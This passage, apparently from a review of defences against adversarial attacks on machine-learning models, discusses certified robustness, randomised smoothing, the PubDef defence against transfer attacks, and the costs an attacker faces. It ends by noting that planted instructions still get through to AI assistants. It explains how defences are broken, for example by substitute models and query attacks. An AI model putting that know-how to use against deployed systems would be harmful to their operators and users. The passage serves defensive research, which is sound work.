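This is strong evidence against trusting a defence that its designers tested only with old attacks. It is weaker evidence that a defence is useless if an attacker with full knowledge can break it. Breaking a defence with full knowledge shows that an attack is possible, but not how hard it would be for somebody who has to discover the details first. Operators can also rely on a secret they can replace after a leak, such as the key in Gmail's scrambling step, although replacing that key means training a new model. It is still sensible to test a defence against an attacker with full knowledge, because the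 test shows an operator what she would lose in a leak.

### Proving that no attack exists

Certified robustness offers a way to end the cycle of new attacks breaking existing defences. The defender proves that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer, including perturbations made by attacks not yet invented.

The made-up classifier with four pixels is simple enough to certify by hand. Its score is $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 4x_4$, and the picture of a dog scores −0.2. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, she can raise the score by at most

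$$\epsilon\,(3 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 10\,\epsilon$$

No change smaller than 0.02 per pixel can therefore turn the dog into a cat. But a simple bound like this one becomes looser at each of a neural network's many layers, so the proof may fail even when no successful attack exists. Gilmer and colleagues point out that computing a network's exact robustness is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in every case.

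Randomised smoothing avoids following the perturbation through the layers. The software adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share $q$ of the noisy copies, no perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can change the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns the share into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a share of 90%, $R$ is 0.32. The software has to estimate the share from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also has to run the model many times for each picture.

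A radius of 0.32 is small for a photograph. An attacker who changed every value in a 299 × 299 colour picture by 8/255, a common limit in attack studies, would make an $L_2$ change of about 16. The certificate also does not cover moving the picture sideways by one pixel, and it guarantees only that the label will not change, whether or not the label is right.

Zhang (2026) adds in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, citing a 2023 review by Li and colleagues, that methods that give meaningful guarantees for small models often do not scale well to large ones. Raff and colleagues are more optimistic about computer vision, where they describe general hardening methods, including a certified one from 2022, as reasonably effective. Certificates seem most useful where the operator has the extra computing power they require and small perturbations are the real threat,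 but few of the attackers in Gilmer and colleagues' list pose that threat.

### Blocking attacks from public models

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) try to stop one specific kind of attack, transfer attacks from public models trained for the same task as the target. They suppose that the operator already keeps the parameters secret and limits and monitors queries. These measures do not prevent such attacks. They also assume that the attacker cannot train a model of her own or send many queries to the target.

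These assumptions leave her with a finite list of options, since she can only pick a public model and a published attack method. That makes the problem a game, in which the defender wants high accuracy and the attacker wants it to be low. Suppose there are two public models, and the defender has trained one model to resist attacks from each. These made-up figures show the defender's accuracy:

| Model the defender uses | Attack from public model 1 | Attack from public model 2 |
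|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 95% |

If the defender always uses A, the attacker will choose public model 2 and limit accuracy to 50%. The defender does better by choosing at random, with a 55% chance of using A. Accuracy is then about 70% against either attack, and no other mixture guarantees more. In Sitawarin and colleagues' version with four public models, the best mixture gave 73.0%.

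Training a single model against all four attacks worked much better, with an accuracy of at least 90.4% against each. PubDef therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[ J\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\, J\big(f(x_i),\, y\big) \Big]$$

where $x$ is an ordinary picture with correct label $y$, $x_i$ is the same picture after attack $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that attack. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best weights, but picking one attack at random at each training step worked well. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, PubDef computes the perturbations on the public models beforehand and reuses them.

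The choice of public models mattered more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues found that they needed one model of each of four kinds: ordinary, hardened against $L_\infty$ changes, hardened against $L_2$ changes, and trained to cope with corrupted pictures. On small photographs, leaving out either of the last two lowered accuracy under attack by about 30 points. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point.

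They tested the result with 11 attack methods on each of the 24 models, which makes 264 attacks, and reported accuracy against whichever attack worked best. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary pictures, then under attack:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
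| No defence | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best white-box adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef was trained against only three or four of the 264 attacks but coped well with ones it had not seen. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% against the attacks used in training and 63.0% against the worst of the others. The paper's introduction overstates PubDef's lead over previous defences on CIFAR-100. It puts the lead at 18 points, but another defence in the same comparison reached 39.1%, which makes it about 12 points.

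PubDef also takes less compute to train. The researchers estimate that 50 rounds of PubDef use as much compute as 26 rounds of white-box adversarial training, and most of that is spent generating the attacks, which only has to be done once. A second model could reuse the attacks and would need only as much compute as about 10 rounds of white-box training.

### What PubDef gives up

An attacker who obtains the parameters can reduce PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so the defence does not suit a product like Cylance's that people can take apart on their own computers. On CIFAR-10, a query attack with access to the model's scores also cut accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise, an existing defence, raised this to 79.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%. The researchers' claim that PubDef provides robustness with almost no loss of accuracy therefore holds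 only if the operator can stop query attacks without lowering accuracy this much.

The assumption that an attacker can't train a substitute is the weakest part of the argument. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes with 800 queries, although their target only had to recognise digits. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined and well-funded attacker could probably do the same for harder tasks and might evade PubDef that way. They tested attacks computed on four public models together, and these worked no better than the best attack from a single model. But the attackers in the Gmail study gained a great deal from training many substitutes of their own.

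PubDef still offers a better trade-off than general hardening for an operator who can keep the parameters secret and mainly fears copied, off-the-shelf attacks. The paper measures how often those attacks fail, but not how much more an attacker would have to spend on an attack that works.

### What an attacker has to pay

Evtimov and colleagues recommend judging defences by how much extra they make an attacker spend. They take the idea from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it the work factor. Perfect security is usually impossible, so the defender tries to make every attack cost more than it is worth.

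An attacker who can choose between several attacks will normally choose the cheapest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a simple trick such as blurring a logo costs her 50 and a computed perturbation costs 500.

| What the defender does | Simple trick | Computed perturbation | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Hardens the model | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Stops the simple trick | impossible | 500 | 500 |
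| Does both | impossible | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Hardening the model achieves nothing until the defender has also stopped the simple trick. After that, its value depends on how much the attacker stands to gain. If a successful attack earns her 200, stopping the trick will make her give up, but if it earns her 2,000, she will switch to the computed perturbation, and the defender will need both measures to stop her.

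The example makes a good case for what an operator should fix first, but a weaker one for what researchers should study. Suppose the operator can stop the simple trick within a year, while a practical way to harden the model takes five years to develop. If researchers wait until the trick has stopped working, attackers who can afford 500 will then face no effective defence for five years. Somebody may also publish a tool that cuts the cost of a perturbation from 500 to 30, which would immediately make perturbations the cheapest route. Raff and colleagues themselves expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest way in eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security.

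Attacks also differ in how long they work. Someone will soon notice a stop sign lying on the ground and put it back up, but a sticker might stay for weeks. If knocking the sign over costs $50 and works for one day, and a sticker costs $500 and works for 50 days, the sticker costs $10 a day instead of $50. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may therefore prefer a less noticeable attack, though it does not have to be undetectable.

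Few papers measure how much a defence adds to the attacker's costs, and the increase can be small. When Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks got past near-duplicate detection, the extra queries cost at most about $18.

### More defence papers, or better use of them

Zhang argues that the field rewards attacks too much and defences too little. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of areas of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The imbalance was larger at security conferences and journals (189 to 90) than at AI ones (332 to 297).

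These ratios are weak evidence about the field as a whole because they depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out the review of certified robustness instead, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defences, raises it to 1.92.

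Zhang's account of why defences are harder to publish is more persuasive. A researcher can show that an attack works by breaking one version of one model, but a defence has to hold up across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the product slow or inaccurate. The 18 broken defences suggest that reviewers should keep that standard high, because publishing more weakly tested defences would not make anyone safer.

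Zhang also considers the objection that the field has enough defensive ideas but fails to turn them into products. Image resizing supports this objection, since commercial assistants were still open to resizing attacks five years after Quiring and colleagues recommended a safe method. Evtimov and colleagues attribute such delays partly to other software, which often depends on the exact pattern of a model's outputs. Some operators therefore had to keep an old model running beside its replacement until the new one had processed enough data. They found it quicker to leave the model alone and put separate defences in front of it.

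Zhang replies that when companies develop defences privately, others cannot test or build on what they learn, and concludes that the field needs both public research and better ways to put it into practice. The balance between the two probably varies by problem. For resizing, developers mostly needed to adopt a known repair. For planted instructions, developers can already limit what an assistant may do, but nobody has a reliable way to make the model itself ignore such text, so progress still depends mainly on research.
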